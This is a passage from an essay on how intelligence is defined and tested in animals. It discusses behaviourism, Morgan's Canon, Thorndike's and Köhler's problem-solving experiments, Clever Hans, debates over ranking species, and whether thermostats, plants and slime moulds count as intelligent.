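Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, admits that arguments of this kind once carried weight with him, but he now rejects them. He writes that psychology "must discard all reference to consciousness" and aim to predict and control behaviour. This programme became known as behaviourism.

Watson objected partly to introspection, the trained observation of one's own mental states, on which Morgan had built his method. Psychologists could not agree on whether there were four sensations of colour or an enormous number. When a psychologist failed to reproduce a result, colleagues blamed the psychologist's introspection, whereas a chemist's colleagues would blame the apparatus or impure chemicals. Watson expected that psychologists who kept to this method would still be arguing over such questions in two hundred years.

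He was just as impatient with the search for signs of consciousness in animals. He argued that an experimenter can assume consciousness is present or absent anywhere in the animal kingdom without changing any problem about behaviour. But only an experiment can show whether a rat learns a task faster with five attempts a day than with one. He remembered a distinguished psychologist who looked over the apparatus for testing animals' colour vision in an attic at Johns Hopkins University and remarked, "And they call this psychology!"

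Watson's argument is persuasive about method, but it does not show that rats lack consciousness. If, as he says, the experiments would be the same whether or not researchers assumed that rats are conscious, they cannot show which assumption is true.

Watson also rejected more than he needed to. His new psychology would never use the words "mind", "content" or "mental states", only terms such as stimulus, response and habit. That excludes an animal's knowledge of how means lead to ends, whether or not the knowledge is conscious, and leaves no way to ask Morgan's question about percepts and concepts. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, replies that scientists routinely infer things they cannot observe, such as quarks. Similarly, researchers can attribute to scrub jays a memory of what happened, where and when, and define that memory by what it enables the birds to do, without first deciding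 what remembering feels like to a jay.

### Morgan's Canon and its misuse

Some behaviourists claimed Morgan as a forefather because of a rule in his 1894 textbook. The rule, known as Morgan's Canon, is that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one suffices. Fitzpatrick quotes a 1943 textbook that presents the rule as advice to explain behaviour by the situation and the animal's bodily mechanisms, without appealing to a mind.

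It is a misreading to take Morgan's Canon as a denial of animal consciousness. Morgan usually had to choose between two explanations that were both mental. For example, a dog that opens a latch may have reasoned about it, or may have come to associate a movement with getting out. Morgan could use the Canon to reject the first explanation and still insist that the dog was conscious. He later added that the rule "by no means excludes" higher processes where there is independent evidence that the animal has them.

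Psychologists have often misread Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, finds this misrepresentation as early as 1899 and as late as 1994. Morgan thought the simpler explanation was often that the animal reasons, and that people wrongly accepted it because it was simple. He pointed out that special creation is a simpler explanation than evolution, and that a sudden rift is a simpler explanation for the Grand Canyon than slow erosion by a river.

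Morgan's own justification was evolutionary. He thought natural selection had more likely varied each faculty separately, so that a dog may surpass a person in one, fall short in another and lack a third, than produced a dog's mind that was a human mind without its highest faculties or with every faculty reduced. If higher faculties evolved from lower ones, some animals will be at a stage before a given higher faculty appeared, so an observer should have good reasons before crediting an animal with it.

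That argument supports caution, but not the conclusion that the animal lacks a faculty which it may have. Fitzpatrick notes that Morgan himself wavered, sometimes using the Canon only to withhold judgement and sometimes to endorse the lower explanation. Many later writers have adopted the stronger version, which Fitzpatrick rejects. He argues that a researcher can remain undecided when the evidence fits both explanations equally well. Researchers can err by crediting animals with too little as well as too much, and a standing preference for the lower explanation makes the first error more likely. That preference can also conflict with evolutionary reasoning. If people and a closely related primate behave alike, it may be more economical to suppose that both inherited one higher faculty from a common ancestor than that two different mechanisms evolved separately.

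Fitzpatrick would drop the Canon and let researchers go by the evidence, including what they know about the species. He accepts, for instance, that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for metacognition. His case against using the Canon to break ties seems right. Researchers have less reason to give up the habit Morgan was trying to teach, of looking for the lower explanation before announcing the higher one and then finding out how the animal had come to behave as it did.

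## What did experiments show about how animals solve problems?

A correct act does not show how the animal came to perform it. Morgan's fox terrier pup, Tony, let himself out into the road by lifting the latch of the gate with his head and waiting for the gate to swing open. A passer-by could not have told whether Tony understood latches, had an inborn tendency to push his head into gaps, or had once lifted the latch by accident and learned to repeat the movement, because the gate would open in each case.

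Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only if they know what the animal has done before and can change the situation and watch again, and they can rarely do either with stories from dog owners.

### Cats in boxes

In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), a monograph with the same title as Romanes's book, Edward Thorndike of Columbia University complained that writers on the subject collected stories of clever animals but never discussed animal stupidity. He proposed to replace the stories with experiments. According to the psychologist Eliot Hearst, his work was the first deliberate and extended use of the experimental method to study how animals learn.

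Thorndike put hungry cats, most of them less than a year old, one at a time into boxes about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, and left food outside where they could see it. In box A, a string ran from the door's bolt over a pulley to a wire loop, which hung six inches above the floor at the front. If the cat clawed or bit the loop, the bolt came loose and a weight pulled the door open. None of the cats had met such a device before. Cats instinctively attack the largest gaps first, so Thorndike kept the widest spaces between the bars away from the loop. Clark (2019), in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, points out that this seemingly simple design contains multiple controls.

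Most of the cats struggled furiously. They squeezed, clawed and bit at anything they could reach, for eight or ten minutes if necessary, and paid little attention to the food. Sooner or later a paw caught the loop. Thorndike then put the cat back and timed it again. One kitten, cat 12, escaped from box A 24 times, and its times in seconds were:

160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28, 20, 30, 22, 11, 15, 20, 12, 10, 14, 10, 8, 8, 5, 10, 8, 6, 6, 7.

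Thorndike argued that the pleasure of getting out strengthened the one movement that had worked, while the useless movements gradually died away. Eventually, seeing the inside of the box was enough to set off the right movement. He called this process association, though people now usually call it trial and error. It requires only that the animal make varied movements and that the result favour one of them, so the animal doesn't need to understand how the loop works.

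He then argued that the cats did not reason. If a cat had seen what to do, its escape times should have fallen suddenly and stayed low. He made an exception for very simple and obvious acts, which a cat might learn from one experience. But he found no such sudden falls in the boxes that required a complicated act or several acts.

Thorndike also tested one of Romanes's examples. Romanes had watched his coachman's cat spring at a door handle, press down the thumb-latch with a paw and push against the door-posts with its hind legs. Romanes concluded that such cats have "a very definite idea as to the mechanical properties of a door". Thorndike built a box with a thumb-latch that dropped back into place unless the cat also pushed the door outwards. All eight cats pressed the latch at some point in their struggles. Five escaped, and three of those learned to go straight to the latch. If three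 cats in eight can do this by accident in a small box, Thorndike wrote, three in a thousand may well do it with an ordinary door or gate.

This means the anecdote is not evidence of reasoning, since Romanes had assumed that accident could not produce the behaviour. But it does not prove that his coachman's cat learned by accident, because neither Romanes nor Thorndike saw the cat's first attempts.

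Gradual learning curves are weaker evidence against reasoning than Thorndike thought. Someone who understands how a stiff lock works will still open it faster after twenty attempts, so gradual improvement may come from growing skill. His method also made it hard for a quick learner to count as a reasoner. Cat 12 went from 160 seconds to 30 on its second attempt, and Thorndike would attribute such a drop to luck. The monograph's best evidence against reasoning comes from cats 1 and 6, which escaped the thumb-latch box several times and later failed to. A cat that had worked out the latch should have been able to use it again, unless it had forgotten or given up trying.

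Romanes had supposed that cats learn about doors partly by watching people, so Thorndike also tested imitation. He put a chick that could not find its way out of a pen with another that could. Over nine trials, the second chick left 36 times in front of the first, which never followed. Another chick got out after its companion had shown the way 44 times, but it left 20 seconds after the companion, and Thorndike could not say whether it had imitated or been lucky.

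Thorndike limited his claims to the animals he had tested, though he thought his results probably applied to other mammals except primates.

### Sticks, strings and fruit

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife, at a research station run by the Prussian Academy of Science. In *The Mentality of Apes*, published in German in 1917 and in English in 1925, he objected that Thorndike's boxes gave the cats little to understand. In one box, only the loop hung inside, and the cat could not work out the mechanism because the string ran outside, where the cat could not see it.

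Köhler therefore blocked the direct way to some food, left an indirect way open, and made sure the animal could see everything it needed. The simplest version is a detour round a fence. When he threw food over a wire fence to a dog, she turned away at once and ran round in a single smooth curve. Hens in easier situations rushed back and forth against the wire, and some got round only when their zigzagging happened to bring them near the end. Köhler thought anyone could see the difference between these two ways of reaching the food.

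The dog did not always go round the fence. When the food landed just beyond the wire in front of her, she stayed where she was and pushed at the fence with her nose. Köhler suggested that the nearness and smell of the food had blocked the idea of going round.

Köhler's best-known experiment was with a chimpanzee called Sultan, who had two hollow canes, each too short to reach a banana outside the bars. Sultan failed to get the banana for over an hour, although he did push one cane along the ground with the other until it touched the fruit. Köhler put a finger into the open end of one cane as a hint, but this didn't help. Köhler then gave up and left Sultan with the canes and a keeper. According to the keeper, Sultan was sitting on a box and playing idly with the canes when he happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed the thinner one into the thicker one, jumped up, ran to the bars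 and began to pull in a banana.

An accident seems to have helped Sultan, and Köhler accepted this. He thought it mattered more that Sultan used the discovery immediately, rejoined the canes whenever they came apart, and later joined three. Another time, Köhler gave him two canes without noticing that the thick one was closed at both ends. Sultan was about to join them when he stopped, turned the thick one round, looked at its other end and dropped them both. When Köhler cut off the closed part, Sultan tried to join them at once. This is better evidence than the original discovery, because a habit of pushing thin canes into thick ones would have led Sultan to try the closed cane too.

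The chimpanzees also stacked boxes to reach fruit that hung from the roof. On 8 February 1914 Sultan stood on one box, saw that the fruit was still too high, and dragged a second box around the room in a temper. Then he suddenly went quiet, pulled the second box over and stood it on the first. A female called Grande eventually built towers of four boxes. But the chimpanzees built clumsily. They twisted the upper box until it stopped wobbling, sometimes moved it from a good position to a bad one, and climbed towers that only their own weight kept upright. Köhler concluded that they understood the idea of putting one box on another but had almost no understanding of balance, and got the boxes to stay up by blind trial. A single success could therefore involve both understanding and trial and error.

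Köhler called this understanding "insight". He credited an animal with it when the animal's action fitted the whole situation from the start and ran to the end without a break. The animal often paused and looked around before acting.

Köhler used a string test to argue that chimpanzees were not just trying movements at random. He tied one end of a string to a heavy stone outside the bars and laid the string at a slant, with its free end within the chimpanzee's reach and fruit fastened halfway along. The stone was too heavy to pull in, so the animal had to pass the string sideways from hand to hand, round one bar after another, until it lay straight out from the bars and the fruit was close enough to grab. Four chimpanzees solved this, while two others only pulled. Köhler noticed that the animals moved the string only towards themselves or sideways in the direction that worked. If they had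 been trying movements at random, he should have seen them move it in many other directions.

### Had the chimpanzees learned it before?

One objection is that the chimpanzees had already done their trial and error during several years in the wild in West Africa, and nobody knew what they had practised there. Köhler answered that people had watched the animals closely since the beginning of 1913, and that for six months before that they had lived in narrow cages with nothing to handle. He also assumed that they had held sticks before, but so have small children, and nobody concludes from this that children use sticks without understanding them.

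He then spelled out what would have to happen by chance if the animal had no understanding. It would have to pick up a stick when food was out of reach, put the far end down behind the food, and then pull, while being just as likely to drop the stick at every stage. It would also have to go through this often enough for the sequence to become smooth. This is a good argument against the view that accident alone produced the behavior, but a weaker one against the more modest view that the chimpanzees had learned the separate parts and only had to combine them.

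Epstein (1984), in *Insight in the Pigeon*, tested the modest view. He suspected that an animal needs two habits before it can solve the box problem: pushing objects towards a target and climbing on objects to reach other objects. Pigeons normally do neither, so he could control exactly what they had learned. Suitably trained pigeons solved problems of this kind. One bird that had learned three separate behaviours combined them to reach a banana using a box. Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, described its solution as "rapid, though not especially insightful".

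A teaching page on animal cognition, *chimp cognition*, makes the fair point that the pigeon needed long and careful training, whereas Sultan had none. Still, the pigeons make it harder to treat a sudden solution as proof of insight, because an animal may quickly combine old habits without surveying the whole problem. Sultan's refusal to try the closed cane is harder to explain this way.

The word "insight" may not explain much about how animals solve problems. Epstein (1985), in *Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, recalls that when a later researcher, Norman Maier, explained sudden solutions in terms similar to Köhler's, the psychologist Clark Hull objected that this only restates "the fact of problem solution in a new terminology". The objection applies less to Köhler, who said he was not offering a theory of intelligent behaviour. His criterion distinguishes one kind of performance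 from the cats' scrambling, but it doesn't explain what happens in the animal's head during the pause.

### When the context changes

Köhler's chimpanzees sometimes applied an old solution where it made no sense. After several weeks of reaching high fruit from boxes, Sultan dragged a box to the bars when the fruit was on the ground outside. Köhler listed all these mistakes. They occurred when an animal was tired or excited, or had repeated a solution too often, and he saw them only in animals that had already used the same method sensibly. A solution that an animal first used with understanding can therefore become a habit, and an observer who starts watching only then will miss the earlier understanding.

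Alexander Hill's fox terrier seems to have made the opposite mistake. It had learned to lift the latch of a box to get biscuit, but it did not at once lift the latch when there was a bone inside. Morgan's explanation in the Encyclopædia Britannica may be right: the dog had not picked out the latch as what mattered.

But Hill changed several things at once. The people had gone, the food was in a new place, and there was a strong smell of meat. Köhler's dog knew how to go round a fence but could not do it with food right in front of her, so the smell of a warm chop bone may have drawn the terrier to the bone and away from the latch. Hill could have changed one thing at a time, either by leaving the box empty and walking away, to see whether the dog would lift the latch with nobody there, or by standing beside the box with the bone inside. Without such tests, we know only that the terrier's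 habit did not transfer immediately to the new situation, not why.

### A horse that answered questions

At about the same time, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans was correctly answering questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar. Wilhelm von Osten had taught him to answer by tapping with a forefoot. A panel of 13 experts under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no sign of trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. Von Osten appears to have been sincere, and Hans also answered questions from other people.

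In *Clever Hans* (1907), Pfungst describes finding the explanation by testing each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not. To keep both men from knowing the answer to a sum, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
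|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, so Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders to find out what. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not. These figures come from the test of the horse's vision, although Horse Journals gives them as the success rates when von Osten did and did not know the answer.

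Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head involuntarily jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he bent forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

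When the jerk came slightly late, Hans was already raising his foot again and had to pull it back in mid-air, so spectators could believe that he had nearly miscounted and then corrected himself. Von Osten theorized that Hans could hear questions spoken silently in a person's mind. When he tested this by muffling the horse's ears, among other methods, Hans failed 95% of the time, as the theory predicted. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans often answered correctly with his hearing supposedly blocked. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's expectations had caused the failures.

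Thorndike had foreseen part of this problem. He thought that dogs seem so intelligent mainly because they attend to people and form associations with what people do. He valued his boxes because the experimenter could not influence the animal inside. Researchers who test AI systems face a similar problem when a system uses clues they did not know they had left.

### Stern's new problems

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern defined intelligence in *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence* as a person's general capacity to adjust his thinking consciously to new problems and conditions of life. Unlike Romanes, Stern held that intelligence consists of coping with what is new. Like Romanes, he used the word "consciously", but a researcher can set an animal a new problem without first settling what it feels.

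S. S. Colvin of Brown University thought the definition "somewhat too narrow". It also does not specify how quickly the animal has to adjust. Cat 12 adjusted to a new condition of life over 24 trials, while Sultan joined his canes after an hour of failure and five minutes of play. If any successful adjustment counts, however slow, the definition covers ordinary trial and error, which most people who stress novelty do not mean to include.

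A second difficulty is telling whether a problem is new to the animal. Hans had the same problem every time, which was to notice when the questioner's head moved, so answering a sum he had never heard before did not mean he had solved a new problem. With Köhler's chimpanzees, a problem that was new at the station might have been familiar from the forest.

*Intelligence?*, a 1922 article, suggests a way for test designers to make sure that a problem is new. Many test-takers should fail, and nearly all who succeed should make many errors first. Thorndike's thumb-latch box comes close to meeting this standard. But Köhler regarded a smooth solution without errors as the best sign of insight, while under this standard it would be a reason to suspect that the animal had met the problem before. Either reading could be correct, and we can't tell which without knowing the animal's history.

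### What a success can establish

Enough successes can rule out luck and show that an animal can produce the right act under the conditions of the test, which is most of what Bryson's definition requires. When the questioner knew the answers, Hans the horse was right about numerals too often for luck to explain. He was intelligent by Bryson's definition, although he was not doing arithmetic. He perceived a context, the questioner's posture, and had learned to connect it with starting and stopping. Pfungst estimated that Hans reacted in about three-tenths of a second to movements so small that people watching for them missed them.

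Hans did have a remarkable ability, but the spectators misidentified it. More correct answers of the same kind would not have corrected them, because a horse that watches its questioner gives the same answers as a horse that can add, unless the questioner doesn't know the answer. Köhler's closed cane worked in the same way, since it distinguished a chimpanzee that looks for a hole from one that just pushes canes together.

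Failures also need to be tested for other explanations. Hans might have failed in blinders because they upset him, and he did tear at his lines. Pfungst could dismiss that explanation because Hans still answered well in blinders whenever he could see the questioner. Hill had no comparable test for his terrier.

How much the cause of Hans's answers matters depends on what someone wants to predict. Whether he could add would have made a practical difference only to someone who asked him sums they couldn't do themselves.

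## Can species be ranked by how well they solve problems?

Pfungst could work out what Clever Hans was doing because he had one horse and could keep changing the test. Ranking species requires doing the same for every animal on the list, although the animals differ in their senses, their bodies and what they will work for. Psychologists have never agreed on a scale, and Macphail (1987) argued in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that nobody had yet shown any non-human vertebrate to be more intelligent than any other.

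### The ladder

In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman and his colleagues compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. Most animal psychologists then worked with white rats, partly because they believed, as Thorndike had, that all animals learn in basically the same way. To test that belief, Bitterman asked whether changes to a task affected different species in the same way, rather than counting which species made the fewest errors.

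One of Bitterman's tasks was serial reversal. An animal learns that one of two options brings food. The experimenter then moves the food to the other option, and switches it again each time the animal adjusts. Rats usually adjust faster as the reversals go on, but Bitterman's goldfish did not. In his other task, both options sometimes brought food, but one did so more often.

In 1965 Bitterman sorted the results into "ratlike" and "fishlike" patterns. Turtles were ratlike in spatial problems, where they chose between places, and fishlike in visual ones. Pigeons were also ratlike in spatial problems, but fishlike on the visual version of the second task. He concluded that as "we ascend the phyletic scale", new ways of adjusting appear in spatial problems before visual ones.

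William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that no such scale exists. The idea of a ladder of nature goes back to Aristotle, but evolution produces a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch. Rats did not descend from goldfish, so a goldfish's performance does not show how the rat's ancestors behaved. Arranging a fish, a turtle, a pigeon and a rat in order therefore cannot show the stages through which intelligence evolved.

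Macphail accepted this but still saw a use for comparing distant relatives. If rats and goldfish formed simple associations equally well, but only rats improved over a series of reversals, rats would have to have some mechanism that goldfish lack. A theory that explains reversal learning by simple association alone would then probably be wrong. The comparison would help explain how rats learn, whatever it meant for evolution. Bitterman later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve.

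### Failure without stupidity

In a 1982 book, Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and found no convincing difference in intellect between any two non-human species. An animal may fail a test because it can't see the signal, doesn't much want the reward, or lacks the hands the task requires. He called such factors contextual variables, although many are features of the animal rather than its surroundings. Treating two species alike doesn't remove them, because it makes no sense to ask whether a goldfish and a rat are equally hungry.

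Bitterman's proposed remedy was to repeat the task at many levels of hunger, then with other foods, and so on. If one species fails every time while the other succeeds under a wide range of conditions, the most likely explanation is a difference in intellect. Researchers rarely did this because it takes so long.

Rats and goldfish reacted differently when experimenters shrank their rewards. Rats that had run down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when they found only 16, and ended up slower than rats that had received 16 all along. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms and then got 4 did not slow down at all. Bitterman thought the rats were disappointed and that goldfish could not form expectations. In his view, a fish could link a stimulus to a response but not to another stimulus.

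His own later experiment overturned that explanation. Goldfish learned to nose a target that showed a line on a coloured background, such as a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. Some of them then learned which of the two lines brought food when both were on black. Finally, they had to choose between plain red and plain green. They learned faster when the rewarded colour was the one they had first seen with the rewarded line, so they had linked the colours to the lines. Macphail also pointed out that even rats don't show the effect when they run down an alley for sugar solution and the experimenter weakens the solution.

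A similar dispute concerned pigeons in the radial maze, where arms lead out from a centre and an animal does well if it remembers which arms it has already emptied of food. Alan Bond and colleagues reported in 1981 that pigeons were much worse at this than rats. Macphail suspected that the maze was responsible for the difference. In 1985, William Roberts and Nelly Van Veldhuizen changed the maze and the training and got pigeons to perform as well as Bond's rats.

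Macphail concluded that psychologists should assume all non-human vertebrates are equal in intellect until someone shows otherwise. He attributed humans' intellectual advantage to a special capacity for acquiring language. He suggested that forming associations might be central to problem-solving in other vertebrates, since it lets an animal detect what causes what, which is useful however the animal lives.

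Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees had little effect on this conclusion. He tested only one species with his sticks and boxes, so the chimpanzees' success doesn't show whether other species could solve the same problems. Macphail cited Epstein's pigeons as a reason not to assume that other species would fail.

### The replies

The journal printed Macphail's article with about thirty commentaries, many of them critical and several about the burden of proof. James Kalat pointed out that one could start by assuming either that all species are equal until someone proves a difference, or that frogs cannot do a complex task until someone shows that they can. Macphail defended the first assumption by asking his opponents to prove the second, which would require showing that frogs fail under every possible condition. Juan Delius compared this argument to the tobacco companies' reasoning that cigarettes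 do no harm because nobody has proved that they do.

Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss thought the usual procedure was biased. When one species does worse than another, researchers adjust the task until it does better and then declare the two equal. But the new version may let the animal succeed without the ability the original task required. The pigeons in the radial maze may be an example. According to Timothy Johnston, they had up to 200 training trials and coloured cards to guide them, which rats don't need.

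Bitterman replied that goldfish had failed to show the disappointment effect with several kinds of food and several measures of behaviour. Toads and painted turtles gave similar results, while monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial showed the effect as rats do. He suggested that the mechanism behind it evolved in a reptilian ancestor of birds and mammals. This is good evidence against Macphail, because a poor choice of reward or apparatus probably wouldn't produce a pattern that matches how the species are related. But it isn't conclusive, because fish, toads and turtles are all cold-blooded and need much less food than mammals do, so differences in motivation could follow the same pattern.

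Macphail would accept a difference between species only after a series of reported failures, but Roger Thomas pointed out that journals dislike publishing failures. Thomas had given rats 300 problems in which they had to pick the odd one out of three objects, with five trials per problem. They did better than chance from the second trial, once they had seen which object brought food, but never on the first, when only the idea of oddness could have helped them. They could evidently see the objects and wanted the food, since they succeeded with the same objects a moment later. A journal had rejected Thomas's report of this result. Macphail answered that the rats might have found the particular objects more noticeable than the oddness, and proposed using each set of objects only once.

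Other critics thought Macphail's definition had settled the matter in advance. He defined intelligence as a general capacity for solving problems, so an ability that serves only one purpose did not count. If birds that learn their songs and birds that don't performed alike on every other task, Macphail would call them equally intelligent. Johnston called this circular. Sara Shettleworth added that an animal able to learn about only a few aspects of the world is surely less intelligent than one that can learn about many. Macphail treated that as a difference in perception, noting that nobody thinks blind people less intelligent than sighted people.

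Macphail was right that a single failure shows very little, and several supposed differences between species had disappeared when someone improved the test. But his evidence is a reason to suspend judgement rather than to assume that species are equal. He conceded that there was "far too little evidence" to adopt his hypothesis with confidence.

### Ability and way of life

Critics such as Johnston and Shettleworth preferred to start from the problems an animal faces in its way of life. Marsh tits hide food in many places and have to find it again. Donald Dewsbury cited work in which Shettleworth and John Krebs found that they do this remarkably well. A bird that eats insects as soon as it catches them does not have this problem, so there is little reason to expect it to have the same memory, or to think it stupid if it does not.

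On the ecological view, animals should learn most easily in conditions like those in which their abilities evolved. Marcia Spetch and Charles Edwards let pigeons fly between scattered perches to find food, instead of walking down the arms of a maze. The pigeons did about as well as rats do in a radial maze, without the long training. Johnston took this as support for the ecological view. Macphail doubted that finding food in metal boxes on the walls of a small room was much like foraging in the wild, and asked what the ecologists would have said if the birds had failed.

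Ecological explanations sometimes fail when researchers test them. Rats tend to leave a place where they have just found food and search elsewhere, and some researchers suggested that this is because a wild rat soon uses up the food in one spot. Water is more likely to remain, so thirsty rats should return to the same place, but in experiments they moved on as readily as hungry ones. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, a study of parrots waiting for a better reward, considers the idea that species which must work or wait for their food should be more patient. But African grey parrots, which eat many kinds of food, outperformed macaws with more specialised diets. An ecologist can always propose some other feature of the animal's life to explain such results, much as Macphail could always propose another contextual variable.

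The approach explains why a species can be excellent at one thing and ordinary at another. Delius and his colleagues found that pigeons beat people at recognising certain rotated shapes, a common task in human IQ tests, so a scale based on that task would rank pigeons above humans. Delius thought the pigeons' advantage was an adaptation to something in the way birds live.

### Is social life the hardest problem?

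Humphrey, who defined intelligence as changing behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence, wanted to know what animals use it for. He complained that many definitions make this question unanswerable. Alice Heim, for instance, defined human intelligence as the ability to grasp the essentials of a situation and "respond appropriately". If "appropriately" means "in a way that helps the animal survive", then intelligence is useful by definition. Bryson's "right thing" could have the same problem. In Humphrey's definition, "valid" means only that the inference is logically sound, so whether the animal benefits from it is still an open question.

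He was puzzled because apes reason impressively in laboratories but seem to have little need to reason in the wild. He spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and thought they led the simplest lives of any animal in the forest, with plenty of food and few predators. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they can learn the technique by trial and error or by copying an older animal, without working anything out.

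Humphrey argued that the difficult part of an ape's life is dealing with other apes. Each ape benefits from keeping its group together, but also from outwitting the other members. It has to predict what they will do while they adjust to what it does. He compared this to chess, in which a player cannot rely on stored knowledge and has to look ahead through a tree of possible replies. If the better players have more offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals, and intelligence keeps rising until its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

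The theory predicts that species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. Humphrey admitted that wolves, which have complex societies, and orang-utans, which are clever but less social, were awkward cases. He also admitted that there was no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence. He suggested a laboratory test of social skill, possibly with a computer-controlled "social robot" as the animal's partner.

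### Thirty-six species and a plastic tube

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues made a much larger comparison, of 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes their two tasks. In one, the animal learned to find food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal made an error if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

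Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' score. Social group size was not a strong predictor, which seems to count against Humphrey, although group size is a crude measure of social complexity. Scores also rose with the variety of the diet, particularly in primates. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* mentions pheasants as a contrary case, since those that performed poorly on the cylinder and similar tasks had wider diets.

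The link with brain volume has not held up well among birds, and MacLean's team tested very few of them. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match the apes despite their smaller brains. Parrots are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether they are bad at holding back a movement or whether the cylinder test measures this badly. Stopping a useless movement and waiting for a better reward may be different abilities, even though people call both "self-control".

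Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed MacLean's results along with other data. They found that the same primates' scores on five inhibition tasks fell into two groups. One group contained the task with the moved food and a task that involved waiting for a larger reward, and the other contained three tasks that involved barriers, doors or cups. They also noted that MacLean's team had not compared the scores with those expected from random choice. Without that comparison, a ranking may include species that were only guessing.

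Dunbar and Shultz concluded that in primates self-control helps to hold a group together, because an animal that stops to feed whenever it likes will lose its companions. Another team had read many of the same scores as evidence about diet. Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for how closely the species are related, saying that earlier analyses had found the correction made no difference. Closely related species may score alike because of common descent, in which case their scores are not independent evidence.

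### Whose test?

When people asked Herbert Roitblat, another commentator, whether pigs are smarter than horses, he used to answer that they might as well ask whether fish move better than horses. Each animal moves well in the surroundings for which it evolved. If researchers judge intelligence the same way, every surviving species does well. J. Gregor Fetterman and Peter Killeen asked whether anyone should call the horseshoe crab dumb for failing at reversals, when it has mastered its way of life for tens of millions of years. If the context in Bryson's definition is always the animal's own, that definition also gives no reason to rank a chimpanzee above a horseshoe crab.

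Giving every species the same test produces a ranking, but the test handicaps some of them. Rodents, for example, score much closer to primates when the test uses smells than when it uses visual cues. Using a task that is strange to every species doesn't solve this, because it may be much stranger to some than to others.

Researchers can avoid part of the dilemma by comparing close relatives on several tasks. If a bird that stores food remembers places better than a related bird that doesn't, but remembers colours no better, its advantage is probably specialised. If it does better at both, the advantage is more general. Either result ranks the two birds only on particular abilities, so someone still has to decide how much each ability counts before ranking them by overall intelligence. Formal measures that average performance over many environments require the same kind of decision.

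## Which machines meet the definition, and which learn from experience?

We have to decide which systems count as intelligent before we can rank them by intelligence. Bryson's definition covers a great many systems, while Romanes's learning criterion, which asks whether an organism changes what it does as a result of its own experience, covers fewer. The two give different answers for some of the cases that people argue about most: a mechanical thermostat, a plant turning to light, a slime mould in a maze, an imaginary machine that looks up everything it says, and a trained language model. Romanes would have ruled out the machines because they are not alive, but it is more useful to set that condition aside at first and ask only whether they learn.

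### Three things without a brain

A typical mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a circuit and the boiler comes on. The thermostat registers the temperature, acts on the boiler and links the two, so it has all three capacities Bryson requires. It does not learn, because any new setting is made by the owner turning the dial. A thermostat that recorded when people were at home and changed its own schedule would meet Romanes's criterion. This is probably why Bryson, in her essay for BBVA OpenMind, says only that "at least mechanical thermostats" cannot modify their intelligence.

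A seedling on a windowsill bends toward the light because a growth hormone collects on the shaded side of its stem and the cells there lengthen. This takes hours, but the window stays in place, so the seedling still does the right thing in time. It needs no practice, so the bending is not evidence of learning. Bryson says that plants cannot learn at all, but that claim is not part of her definition, and the experiments on *Mimosa* may yet prove it wrong.

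The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single huge cell with millions of nuclei and no nervous system. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes how Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues spread it through a maze in 2000, with food at two points. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until a single tube joined the two points by the shortest path. Nakagaki's team wrote that cellular materials "can show a primitive intelligence".

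The mould finds the shortest route through the maze without a map. Every part of the cell contracts and relaxes rhythmically, and the parts that touch food do so faster, which sends waves through the rest of the cell. Tubes that lie along the direction of the waves carry more fluid and thicken, while those across it carry less and decay. The shortest route carries the most fluid, so its tubes survive. This meets Bryson's definition, because the cell detects food, moves its body and connects what it detects to how it moves.

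In Times Higher Education, Nakagaki asked whether something without consciousness can be intelligent. He pointed out that cyclists keep their balance using calculations they could not explain. He believes that all living things process information unconsciously in this way, but he left open whether that counts as intelligence.

Psychologists usually put animals in mazes to study learning, and they run the same animal many times. Reid points out that researchers have never given an individual slime mould the same maze twice. The famous maze result therefore can't show whether the mould learns.

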